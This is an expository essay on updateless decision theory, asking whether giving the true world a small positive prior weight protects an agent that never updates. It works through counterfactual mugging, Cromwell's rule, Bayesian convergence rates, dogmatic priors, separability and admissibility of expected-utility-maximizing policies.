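# Whether small positive prior weights protect an agent that never updates

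## Priors, policies and agents that do not update

In decision theory, an updateless agent chooses a complete plan of action using its initial probabilities and keeps to that plan whatever it later observes. Most accounts of rational choice instead describe an agent that revises its probabilities in light of new evidence and then takes the act that looks best under the revised probabilities. The two agents behave alike in most problems, but they differ when the payoff in one possible situation depends on what the agent would do in another. In these cases, an updateless agent will sometimes accept a loss to gain a benefit in a situation that it knows did not occur.

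Starting probabilities matter far more than usual for an agent that never updates. An agent that updates can recover from a bad prior if it gave the truth some probability, but without updating it keeps that prior permanently, and it is not obvious how much a small prior weight on the truth then helps.

### Worlds, weights and policies

A *world* is one complete way things might be, including ordinary facts, such as which way a coin lands, and the rules for how the agent's behavior earns rewards. Before observing anything, the agent has a *prior*, which gives each world a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to one. A world's prior weight is its probability at the outset. The true world has weight *w*, and a rival world has weight *v*. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and the examples below count one dollar as one unit.

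The textbook way to learn from an observation is to *condition* on it. The agent strikes out every world that the observation contradicts and divides the remaining weights by their total, so that they add up to one again. The resulting weights are the *posterior*. For example, if three worlds have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an observation rules out the first, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. An *updater* conditions after every observation and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the worlds, weighted by their current weights.

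A *policy* is a rule that fixes an act for every history of observations the agent might have. Someone who will see either clouds or a clear sky, and can take an umbrella or leave it, has four policies: always take it, never take it, take it only under clouds, or take it only under a clear sky. With *k* possible acts and *n* possible histories, there are *k* to the power *n* policies. For any realistic agent that list is too long to go through, so the definitions here describe an ideal rather than a method anyone could run.

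The expected utility of a policy is the sum, over all worlds, of the world's weight times the utility the policy brings there:

EU(π) = Σ pᵢ × Uᵢ(π)

Here π is the policy, pᵢ is the prior weight of world *i*, and Uᵢ(π) is what the agent gets in world *i* if π is its policy. Uᵢ(π) depends on the whole policy, possibly including what it prescribes for observations the agent never makes in world *i*. Nearly everything unusual about updateless agents comes from this dependence.

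An *updateless agent* follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its original prior. McAllister (2011) writes this procedure as an algorithm in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before looking at any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and stores the best one. When an input arrives, it looks up the output in the stored mapping, without calculating expected utility again.

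### Reacting to evidence without reweighting

An updateless agent can still act on what it sees, although the word "updateless" suggests otherwise. For example, it can follow the policy "take the umbrella only if it is cloudy", which leads to different acts after different observations. The agent keeps the prior weights it used to judge that policy, whatever it observes.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an urn holding five red and five white balls, which are drawn out one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The worlds are the possible orders of drawing, all with equal weight, and a policy assigns a prediction to every history of colours. Dai points out that the best policy is always to state the fraction of the remaining balls that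 are red, exactly as an updater would.

A short calculation shows how fixed weights can produce this. Take the prediction *q* that the policy prescribes after one red ball. Orders that begin red-red have a total weight of 2/9, and orders that begin red-white have 5/18. The part of EU that depends on *q* is therefore

(2/9) log q + (5/18) log(1 − q)

and it is largest at q = 4/9, which is the proportion of red among the nine balls left. The orders that begin with white still carry half of all the weight. But they add the same amount to EU whatever *q* is, so they have no influence on the choice of *q*. An updater would strike them out and double the weights of the rest, and doubling both terms leaves the best *q* where it was.

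So an updateless agent can disregard the worlds that its observations have ruled out without setting their weights to zero. Dai adds that the agent may disregard a world only if it never receives the present observation there and nothing there depends on how it would respond to that observation. Both conditions hold in the urn example, but it is easy to invent a case in which the second fails.

### Counterfactual mugging

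The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is entirely honest and very good at predicting what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid the $100 if asked, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. The agent first hears of the arrangement when Omega reports tails and asks for the money.

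There are two worlds, each with a weight of 0.5, and two policies worth considering.

| Policy | Tails world | Heads world | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When Omega reports tails, an updater conditions on the report and assigns probability one to the tails world. Paying there costs $100 and brings in nothing, so the updater refuses. The updateless agent also knows that the coin landed tails, but it pays because its policy is to pay when Omega reports tails. It chose that policy because of what it earns in the heads world. Since the coin actually landed tails, the updater ends up $100 better off.

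Nesov's thought experiment rules out the usual reasons to pay. The agent did not know of the deal beforehand, so it could not have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, which would have made paying the cheaper option once the coin had landed. Omega will never come back, so a reputation for paying is worth nothing. The coin is deterministic, so even someone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics cannot count on there being many luckier copies of the agent. The only remaining reason to pay is a benefit in a world that does not exist, and Nesov ends by asking whether giving up the money on those terms counts as winning.

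Readers disagree about the case, and the wording seems to be part of the reason. According to an entry on the problem at the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most people will agree to pay if Omega is a familiar part of the environment and regularly makes such requests.

The predictor can be far from perfect. If Omega is right with probability *a*, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000*a* − 0.5 × 100 and the policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × 10,000(1 − *a*). Paying is worth more when *a* exceeds 50.5 per cent.

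The problem can also arise without a predictor like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, contains a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so he says one and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. To get the lower average loss, she has to keep a low card hidden even though showing it would save her money.

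### Why some theorists want agents to pay

Nesov posted his case on 19 March 2009 and Dai's essay followed on 13 August, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. The essay describes updateless decision theory, though the name came later. Dai imagines a decision algorithm that has preferences about how a collection of programs will run. Each program is a candidate for the world the algorithm lives in, and some of them call the algorithm as a subroutine. Given an input, the algorithm works out what would happen in all of the programs if it returned each possible output. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program a few lines long (with heads and tails swapped), in which the agent starts with $100. The policy of paying then has an expected balance of $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing, so the gap is again $4,950.

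Dai's original version chose an output only for the input it had received, which turned out to be a flaw. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates this with an agent that sees how a coin landed and can then ask for $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same sum after the opposite result. If the agent considers only its present answer and expects that it would have said $10 in the other case, it does best to say $10 now. An agent that compares whole policies will ask for $20 either way, because that policy pays the most. Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies, as does the updateless agent defined above.

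The main argument for choosing without updating is that it removes a conflict between the agent's earlier and later preferences. LessWrong calls this conflict dynamic inconsistency. An agent has it if, given an early chance to commit itself, it would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make on the spot. Both leading theories of choice are dynamically inconsistent in Nesov's problem. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. Under the usual form of either theory, the agent refuses Omega once the coin has landed, but would have committed to paying if offered the chance early enough. For causal decision theory, that chance must come before Omega examines the agent. After that, the agent can no longer affect the prediction, so it declines to commit even while the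 coin is still in the air. An updateless agent doesn't need to commit in advance, because it already does what it would have committed to do.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a more general argument for choosing among policies. They grant that acting on one's observations in the ordinary way is usually the best policy. But an agent that chooses among policies can always pick that one, whereas an agent that conditions on its observations first cannot always imitate the best policy, so the agent that chooses among policies does better when the two methods disagree. In their example, a blackmailer has a computer virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the victim, an artificial agent that trades stocks, pays $100 million. The blackmailer predicts the victim's behaviour and releases the virus only if quite sure the victim will pay.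 A victim that decides once the virus is out will pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so it gets blackmailed. If the victim has a policy of refusing, the blackmailer does not release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for choosing among policies in 1994, and to later work by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne and by Meacham.

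"Does better" here means only better on average over the worlds in the prior, weighted by their prior probabilities. The blackmail victim also does better in the world it actually ends up in, which makes that example persuasive, but the agent that pays Omega does not.

### Where the weights come from

The case for paying depends on the agent giving heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a reply to Nesov, questions where these probabilities come from. The immediate answer is that Omega described the coin as fair, which is enough for a puzzle on paper. The reader gives the agent the story's probabilities as its prior, even though the coin already shows tails when the story opens. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that no real agent gets its prior this way. A real agent has to find out what problem it faces, so it must start with a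 broad prior that gives some weight to a great many worlds, including very odd ones.

A broad prior also matters to an updateless agent because the agent makes all its choices from the standpoint of its earliest self. *Embedded Agency* observes that this makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation that might arise. A prior that already contains all the possibilities meets this requirement. But its weights must add up to one, so spreading them over so many worlds may leave very little for the real one.

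Suppose the prior gives the real world a weight of one in a million. This need not be a disaster for an agent that updates, because evidence can raise the weight. Cromwell's rule, the familiar advice not to assign zero probability to anything logically possible, relies on this. An updateless agent uses the same one-in-a-million weight whenever it compares policies, and the policy it chooses may accept losses in the real world in exchange for gains in worlds that were never real. Does such a small weight protect the agent at all?

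## What a small positive weight does for an agent that updates

An agent that updates can recover from giving the true world a small prior weight, as long as observations keep coming in and the true world fits them better than its rivals do. The time this takes grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks, so even an extremely small weight adds little delay, but no observation can raise a weight of exactly zero.

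### Cromwell's rule

In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that when a quantity has finitely many possible values, none should get probability zero. Conditioning multiplies the old probability of each value by a number that depends on the evidence, so a value that starts at zero stays at zero. If every value starts above zero, data can eventually make the true one almost certain. Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

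Cromwell's rule forbids unwarranted probabilities of one as well as zero. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, adds it to the laws of probability as the condition that a proposition has probability one only if it follows logically from what the agent knows or assumes. Logical conclusions are exempt, so someone who works out the millionth digit of pi may give every other value for that digit probability zero. Lindley's best-known illustration is the advice to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", from his book *Making Decisions* (quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*). He thinks one in a million is enough. With a probability of zero, the agent would not change its mind even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

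It is easy to give zero probability by accident to something you might later observe. In Lindley's example from 1980, a scientist models a long string of zeros and ones as independent tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. This is consistent with the laws of probability, but the model implicitly gave zero probability to every bias other than one half. If the scientist treats the bias as unknown, the model can handle the string of zeros but not a strictly alternating string, where its forecast stays near one half even though the next digit is obvious. Letting each digit depend on the one before fixes this, but the new model fails on a string of repeated 011s. Lindley advises working with a simple model at a probability close to one, while leaving enough probability for alternatives that you can abandon the model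 when the data look wrong.

The scientist cannot detect the mistake from within their own beliefs. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 30 per cent of the events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen. Lindley cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid that every agent of this kind assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. That includes the agent who believes the coin is fair, and who therefore always gave a long run of zeros a very low probability.

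### Regularity

Cromwell's rule is closely related to what philosophers call *regularity*, the principle that only impossible propositions should get probability zero. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny defended it in 1955, and David Lewis in 1980. One reason for it is that a zero permits pointless losses. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) points out that an agent that gives a proposition probability zero may agree, for nothing in return, to pay £1 if the proposition is true. The other reason, which matters more for an agent that updates, is that evidence can't confirm a theory that starts at probability zero. Pruss (2021) gives the example of the theory of relativity, which evidence ought to be able to confirm.

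*Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) argues at length against regularity as a requirement of rationality. Infinite cases are an obvious difficulty. If infinitely many lottery tickets are equally likely to win, they can't each have a positive probability, because the probabilities of enough tickets would add up to more than one. An agent can avoid this problem if it can list the worlds one after another and is willing to weight them unequally. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive and never add up to more than one. When the possibilities form a continuum, as the biases of a coin do, Lindley asks instead for a probability density that is nowhere zero.

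Conditioning also gives probability one to propositions that are not truths of logic. An updater that has seen a coin land tails, for example, is certain that it did. Easwaran (2014) thinks regularity can survive this if conditioning makes the evidence necessary from the agent's point of view, rather than merely giving it probability one. Learning depends on whether the agent wrongly assigned probability zero to anything before the evidence arrived.

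### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The simplest way to see how fast a small weight recovers is to follow the ratio between two worlds. Suppose the true world T has weight *w* and a rival R has weight *v*. Each fixes how probable an observation E is, though not necessarily whether E happens. Conditioning on E gives

P(T | E) = w × P(E | T) / P(E)

P(R | E) = v × P(E | R) / P(E)

where P(E) is the probability the agent gave to E beforehand, averaged over all its worlds. Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E) and leaves

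new odds = (w / v) × P(E | T) / P(E | R)

The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the observation was in the true world than in the rival. No other world affects these odds.

A stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one at random and tosses it three times, getting heads each time. The odds that it is the two-headed coin start at 1 to 2. Each head is twice as probable with that coin, so three heads multiply the odds by eight and bring them to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Someone certain from the start that the coin was fair would begin with odds of zero, and multiplying by eight would leave them at zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* describes this in logarithms, where evidence adds to the log odds instead of multiplying the odds. Probabilities of zero and one have infinite log odds, so no finite amount of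 evidence can move an agent to or from them.

### The price of a small weight

After *n* observations, the log odds of the true world against the rival are ln(w/v) plus the logarithms of *n* likelihood ratios. If the observations are independent and all of one kind, these logarithms have a fixed average in the true world, which is

D = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible results *x* of one observation, p(x) is the chance of *x* in the true world and q(x) is its chance in the rival. Statisticians call D the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It measures how much evidence an average observation provides against the rival when the rival is false. D is zero if the two worlds give every result the same chance, and positive otherwise. So the odds after *n* observations are roughly

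(w / v) × exp(nD)

They are even when nD equals ln(v/w). If the rival started with almost all the weight, that happens after about ln(1/w)/D observations.

Take a coin that really lands heads 70 per cent of the time, with a fair coin as the rival. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and every tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The average gain in log odds is

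D = 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so an agent that gave the true world a weight of one in a million reaches even odds after about 168 tosses. A weight of one in a trillion is a million times smaller but only doubles the number of tosses, to about 336. Even a weight of one in 10¹⁰⁰ takes only about 2,800 tosses.

These are typical figures, and an unlucky run of tails can make the wait much longer. After 336 tosses, an agent that started at one in a million should typically have odds of about a million to one in favour of the truth, but in roughly one run in forty the odds will still be against it. The wait depends much more on D than on the weight. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time rather than 70, D falls to about 0.0002, and the agent with a weight of one in a million needs about 69,000 tosses.

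A positive weight can therefore still be too small to be useful. An agent that will see only 1,000 tosses of the 70 per cent coin can't expect to reach even odds from a weight below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Pruss notices that the argument from learning proves more than regularity requires, because a prior merely above zero isn't enough to make a theory open to confirmation.

### A bound on total error

A real agent considers many rival hypotheses at once, and some of them may make nearly the same predictions as the true one. A result by the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter covers all the rivals together. It concerns the agent's predictions rather than its weights, and its proof is short.

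The probability the agent gives in advance to any string of observations E is an average over its worlds. The true world contributes w × P(E | T) to that average and nothing in it is negative, so

P(E) ≥ w × P(E | T)

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, use the same inequality and describe such a prior as holding a "grain of the truth". Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

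ln( P(E | T) / P(E) ) ≤ ln(1/w)

for a string of any length. The left side is a running total. Each new observation adds the logarithm of its true chance divided by the chance the agent gave it. On average, that addition equals the divergence D between the true chances and the agent's forecast at that moment. The expected total of these divergences, over an unlimited future, is therefore at most ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, it is at most 13.8.

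When there are two possible results, the divergence is at least twice the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. So a forecast that is off by 20 percentage points or more uses up at least 0.08 of the 13.8, and the agent can expect to make at most 173 such forecasts in its lifetime. The 168 tosses in the coin example are close to this limit.

If the worlds involve no chance, the bound holds without any averaging. Suppose the agent always predicts whichever of two results has more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, the worlds that implied the wrong result held at least half of the remaining weight, and the observation eliminates them. Each mistake therefore cuts the remaining weight by at least half, but that weight can never drop below the true world's weight *w*, because the true world is never eliminated. An agent that gave the true world a weight of one in a million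 can be wrong at most 19 times, however many predictions it makes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the corresponding result for Solomonoff's prior, which covers every sequence a computer could produce and favours those with short programs. The number of mistakes is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the true sequence. They also note the weakness Pruss has in mind, which is that if this length exceeds the number of predictions the agent makes in its life, the agent could get every one wrong without exceeding the bound.

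As Sterkenburg and de Heide explain it, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that an updating agent with a grain of the truth will, with probability one in the true world, come to give all future events nearly their true probabilities. Agents with very different priors end up agreeing for the same reason. Lindley thinks this happens in science, where data bring researchers who initially disagree to a consensus that looks like objectivity.

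### Where the protection runs out

None of this helps if the true world is not among those the agent considers. Sterkenburg and de Heide emphasise that no agent can include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory, and that a standard updater gives any hypothesis proposed later a probability of zero, which updating never raises. If the agent can add hypotheses as it goes along, an endless supply of false ones can each take enough probability to keep its forecasts permanently inaccurate. The evidence also has to distinguish the true world from its rivals. If two worlds give every observation the same chance, D is zero and the odds between them never change. This does not harm the agent's forecasts, but it can greatly harm its choices if the same act has different rewards in the two worlds.

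The agent may also have to give something up to get evidence. In the example, the agent saw the coin land whatever it did, but often an agent can learn what an act leads to only by trying it. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a shop that must choose between two prices without knowing how many customers would buy at each. He showed that even if the shop experiments in the way that maximizes its expected profit, it may settle on the worse price forever.

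Suppose an agent must choose between two slot machines and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The first machine is known to pay $1 half of the time. The second pays $1 either 70 per cent of the time, which the agent gives a weight of one in a million, or 30 per cent of the time. If the agent could watch the second machine for free and it was the good one, about 41 plays would bring the odds to even. But the agent's first play of that machine costs 20 cents on average if the machine is bad, and at best it gains 20 cents on every play if the machine is good. Trying it can be worthwhile only if the agent has about a million plays ahead of it. With fewer, it stays with the first machine, learns nothing about the second, and keeps its weight of one in a million forever. For a small weight w, the number of plays required therefore grows in proportion to 1/w instead of ln(1/w).

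Leike and Hutter give a more extreme example using AIXI, Hutter's idealized updater, which gives positive weight to every environment a computer could simulate. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, they add an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's original prior would lead it to expect as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. They give this environment 1/ε times as much weight as everything in the original prior combined, where ε is a small number. The result, which they call a *dogmatic prior*, still gives positive weight to every computable environment.

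Suppose ε is 0.05 and rewards run from 0 to 1. The odds in favour of the punishing environment start at 20 to 1. While the agent presses left, the punishing environment and the original prior give every observation the same probability, so the odds stay at 20 to 1. Pressing right is worth at most 1/21, or a little under 0.05, because it gives no reward if the punishment is real and at most 1 if it isn't. As long as pressing left looks worth more than 0.05, the agent presses left. If the left button really gives 0.1 and the right button gives 1, the agent can collect 0.1 indefinitely. Its predictions about the left button may be excellent, and the bound on total error still holds, because it never has to predict what would happen if it pressed right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches the same result by giving each environment a punishing twin with a much larger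 weight.

Leike and Hutter say that adding an exploration component can alleviate the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one option. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws a world at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that world were real. In the slot machine example, it would eventually try the second machine, but only after about a million draws on average.

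## What positive weights guarantee an agent that never updates

An updateless agent's weights never change, so evidence can't raise a small one. In many ordinary problems, the agent still does exactly what an updater with the same prior would do. In the remaining problems, a positive weight still prevents one kind of mistake, which is giving something up in the true world without gaining anything in any other.

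### Worlds with histories of their own

Worlds are *separable* if the payoff in each depends only on what the agent does at histories that occur in that world. The two worlds of counterfactual mugging are not separable, since the payoff under heads depends on what the agent would do under tails. The worlds in most everyday problems are separable. For example, whether an umbrella keeps you dry today doesn't depend on what you would have done under a clear sky.

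In the simplest case, every history occurs in only one world. Suppose that a history h occurs only in world *i*, which contributes pᵢUᵢ(π) to expected utility. The act that the policy prescribes at h can then affect expected utility only through Uᵢ. Multiplying utilities by a positive pᵢ doesn't change their order, so the agent chooses the act that is best in world *i*, whether pᵢ is one half or one in a trillion. If pᵢ is zero, the act at h doesn't affect expected utility, so any act is as good as any other.

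*Geometric UDT*, an essay on whether an updateless machine could learn what people value, gives an example in which the designers of a superintelligent machine have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows. In rainbow-world, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, rainbows are worth nothing and a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to maximize. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine can observe enough about humans to tell which world it is in. The table shows the expected utilities of its four policies at even odds, as in the essay, and under a prior that gives puppy-world a weight of one in a million.

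| Policy | Rainbow-world | Puppy-world | Expected utility at even odds | Expected utility with puppy-world at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 | 99.9999 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 | 0.00009 |
| Make whatever is worthless in the actual world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make whatever is valuable in the actual world | 100 | 90 | 95 | 99.99999 |

If puppy-world has weight *q*, the policy that matches the world beats always making rainbows by 90*q* and always making puppies by 100(1 − *q*). Both differences are positive for every *q* strictly between 0 and 1. A machine that finds itself in puppy-world will therefore make puppies, even though it still gives that world a weight of one in a million when it compares policies.

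With a weight of one in a million, however, matching the world has an expected utility only 0.00009 higher than always making rainbows. The guarantee assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum. An agent that rounds its expected utilities to three decimal places could settle on always making rainbows, and would then get nothing in puppy-world, where 90 was available. An updater has more room for error because it conditions on what it saw before choosing, so it compares 90 with 0.

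### Worlds that share a history

An agent's observations usually fit more than one world. If the machine could observe nothing about humans, both worlds would contain the same single history, and it would have to make the same thing in both. Rainbows would be worth 100(1 − *q*) and puppies 90*q*, so it would make puppies only if *q* were above 10/19, or about 53 per cent. A small positive weight on puppy-world would therefore not change what the machine makes.

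Now give the machine a sensor that reports "puppies" or "rainbows" and is right 90 per cent of the time in either case. Strictly speaking there are now four worlds, since puppy-world with a correct report and puppy-world with a mistaken one are different ways things might be. A report of "puppies" occurs in two of the four. One is puppy-world with a correct report, which has weight 0.9*q*, and the other is rainbow-world with a mistaken report, which has weight 0.1(1 − *q*). The act that the policy prescribes after this report contributes to expected utility as follows:

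make puppies: 0.9q × 90 = 81q

make rainbows: 0.1(1 − q) × 100 = 10(1 − q)

Puppies are the better choice if *q* is above 10/91, or about 11 per cent. An updater makes the same choice, because conditioning on the report divides both sides of the comparison by the same number.

The argument works for any separable worlds. An act at a history affects only the worlds where that history occurs, and those worlds enter the sum in the same proportions as in the updater's posterior. If the agent acts many times, it agrees with the updater only if the updater plans ahead, and the agreement is about the best way to continue from each history rather than about a single act.

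The logarithmic penalty for a small weight therefore carries over to the updateless agent. If the machine receives a series of independent reports, each "puppies" report multiplies the odds of puppy-world by nine and each "rainbows" report divides them by nine. A machine that started puppy-world at one in a million makes puppies once it has seen seven more "puppies" reports than "rainbows" reports. If it started at one in a trillion, the difference must be thirteen.

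An updateless agent with the same prior as the updater also fails in the same ways. The problem of the two slot machines and the environment that punishes any departure from pressing the left button are both separable, so the updateless agent refuses to try the second slot machine and keeps pressing left.

Economists call this agreement between an advance plan and a later choice dynamic consistency, and Hanany and Klibanoff describe it as the primary justification for updating by Bayes' rule. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, pairs it with consequentialism, which means roughly that an agent's preferences after an observation ignore what would have happened in the cases now ruled out. An agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule can have both properties in the problems economists normally study, where the worlds are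 separable. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that maximizes expected utility has to give up dynamic consistency if it updates and consequentialism if it is updateless.

*Geometric UDT* mentions a common belief among people who favour updateless theories that the updateless agent will act like an updater wherever that is best. The essay says in a note that this is not strictly a theorem and that a proof would need more assumptions. Assuming separability is enough to prove it.

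### No losses for nothing

When worlds are linked, the agent's act at one history can change the payoff in a world where that history never occurs, so the argument about terms no longer works, but a weaker guarantee still holds. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A policy is *admissible* if no other policy dominates it, including any mixture that picks among several policies at random with fixed probabilities. A mixture's utility in a world is its average utility there.

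If there are finitely many worlds and the prior has full support, the policy with the highest expected utility is admissible. To prove this, suppose that a policy ρ dominates π and beats it by an amount *d* in world *j*. Then

EU(ρ) − EU(π) = Σ pᵢ × (Uᵢ(ρ) − Uᵢ(π)) ≥ pⱼ × d > 0

because none of the terms is negative and the one for world *j* is positive. So π did not have the highest expected utility. It makes no difference to the proof why a policy has the utility it has in a given world, and the guarantee covers predictors, blackmailers and every other kind of link between worlds. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove it in a more general setting, and mention that game theorists have read full support as a sign of caution.

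In a version of counterfactual mugging without the reward, Omega asks for $100 after tails and gives nothing after heads. Paying loses $100 in the tails world and makes no difference in the heads world, so refusing dominates. An updateless agent refuses as long as its prior gives tails any positive weight. If its prior gives tails zero weight, both policies have an expected utility of zero, so maximizing expected utility permits a policy of paying. An agent with that policy loses $100 if the coin does land tails, and it isn't rewarded in any world. An updater with the same prior couldn't condition on the report of tails, because that would require dividing by zero.

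Pointless losses of this kind are a standard reason for regularity, which some earlier writers called "strict coherence". Easwaran examines Brian Skyrms's version of the argument. Skyrms assumes that an agent considers a bet fair if its price equals the agent's probability of winning times the stake. If that probability is zero, the fair price is $0, and anyone who sells the bet at that price can lose but can't gain.

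Easwaran rejects the assumption about exact prices. On his view an agent must prefer the option with the strictly higher expected value, but when the expected values are equal, something else may decide. Here the agent can break the tie by noticing that one side of the bet has a chance of losing and none of winning. The usual Dutch book arguments still work after this change. In them an incoherent agent is certain to lose some definite amount, so the bookmaker can make every price slightly more attractive and still leave the agent worse off.

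This reply conflicts with Continuity, one of the standard axioms behind expected utility, as Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, so that the probability of every toss landing heads is zero. X pays $10 if every toss is heads, Y pays $1 in the same case, and Z is a certain loss of $10. If dominance breaks ties, X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. But any gamble with a positive chance of Z has a negative expected value, and the expected value of Y is zero, so no gamble between X and Z is better than Y. Anyone who keeps all the standard axioms therefore cannot use dominance as a tie-breaker.

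With finitely many worlds, a much simpler solution is to give each one a positive weight. The economist Peter Hammond proposes axioms for choice in decision trees that lead to a form of expected utility with no zero probabilities.

### Weights smaller than any ordinary number

Some possibilities seem too improbable to have any ordinary positive probability. Easwaran's example is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The chance that its centre lands exactly on the vertical line through the middle is less than the chance that it lands in a strip around that line. The strip can be as narrow as we like, so the chance of hitting the line is below every positive fraction, even though the dart could land there. Skyrms and David Lewis proposed giving such possibilities an *infinitesimal* probability, which is above zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n.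 Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that a consistent number system can contain such quantities.

An infinitesimal weight is positive, so the two-line proof still holds and the agent still avoids losses that bring no gain in any other world, but it gets hardly any more protection than that. Suppose the true world has an infinitesimal weight, and a policy gives up $1 million there to gain one cent in a rival world of weight 0.001. The gain adds $0.00001 to expected utility. The loss subtracts a million times an infinitesimal, which is still infinitesimal and so smaller than $0.00001. The same is true of a trillion-dollar loss. The true world affects the choice only when two policies are exactly tied on everything else.

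Game theorists deliberately use a related device called lexicographic beliefs. *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption* (Dekel et al., 2016) discusses a player, Ann, who is sure that her opponent Bob is rational but also wants to be cautious and rule out none of his possible actions. She can do both with a ranked list of priors, turning to a lower one only where the higher ones leave her indifferent. An updateless agent whose true world appears only in the second prior on such a list has the same protection as one that gives that world an infinitesimal weight.

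Kosonen doubts that infinitesimals repair expected utility theory even in her coin example. If they only break ties, Continuity still fails. If they do more, the agent is no longer following standard expected utility theory, and the role of the infinitesimals is unclear. She notes that a defender could weaken Continuity to allow them.

Infinitesimals don't help much with learning either. Easwaran points out that an updater can raise an infinitesimal probability to an ordinary one only by observing something that had an infinitesimal (or zero) prior probability. If the agent gives some ordinary weight to a coin being fair, any particular sequence of a million tosses has a tiny but ordinary probability. So a world with infinitesimal weight stays infinitesimal after a million tosses, or any other finite number. Whether infinitesimals give every possibility a positive probability is also disputed.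 Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, examines an argument by Alan Hájek, Easwaran and especially Alexander Pruss that infinitesimals only move the difficulty to larger sets of possibilities, where events with the lowest possible probability can again happen.

### Infinitely many worlds

An agent can give positive weight to every world in an infinite list, but admissibility may then fail. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) compares two gambles on the same coin tosses. The first pays 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ⅛ and so on. The second always pays twice as much. Each possible outcome adds ½ to the first gamble's expected value and 1 to the second's, so both expected values are infinite. An agent that compares only expected values therefore has no reason to prefer the second gamble, although it pays more whatever happens.

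The two-line proof fails here because it subtracts one infinite total from another. If the expected utilities are finite, the difference between them is again a sum with no negative terms and at least one positive term, so the policy with the highest expected utility is admissible. A limit on how good or bad any outcome can be is enough to keep expected utilities finite.

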